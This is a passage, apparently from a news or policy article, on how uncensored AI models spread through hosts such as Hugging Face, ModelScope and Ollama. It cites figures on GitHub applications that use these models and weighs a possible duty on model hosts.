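A duty on model hosts would cover both producers and redistributors. It would still leave gaps, since Lin and colleagues found a third of their uncensored models on at least one of five other hosts, including China's ModelScope. But convenience seems to matter a great deal to app developers. On GitHub, the number of new applications using uncensored models began to climb in mid-2025, months before the new software increased the supply of models. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, which 43% of the applications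 mention in their instructions. Hartford's models alone power 499 of the 1,643 applications, largely because Ollama offers them by default. If Ollama stopped doing so, developers could still download the same models from Hugging Face, but they would have to look for them.
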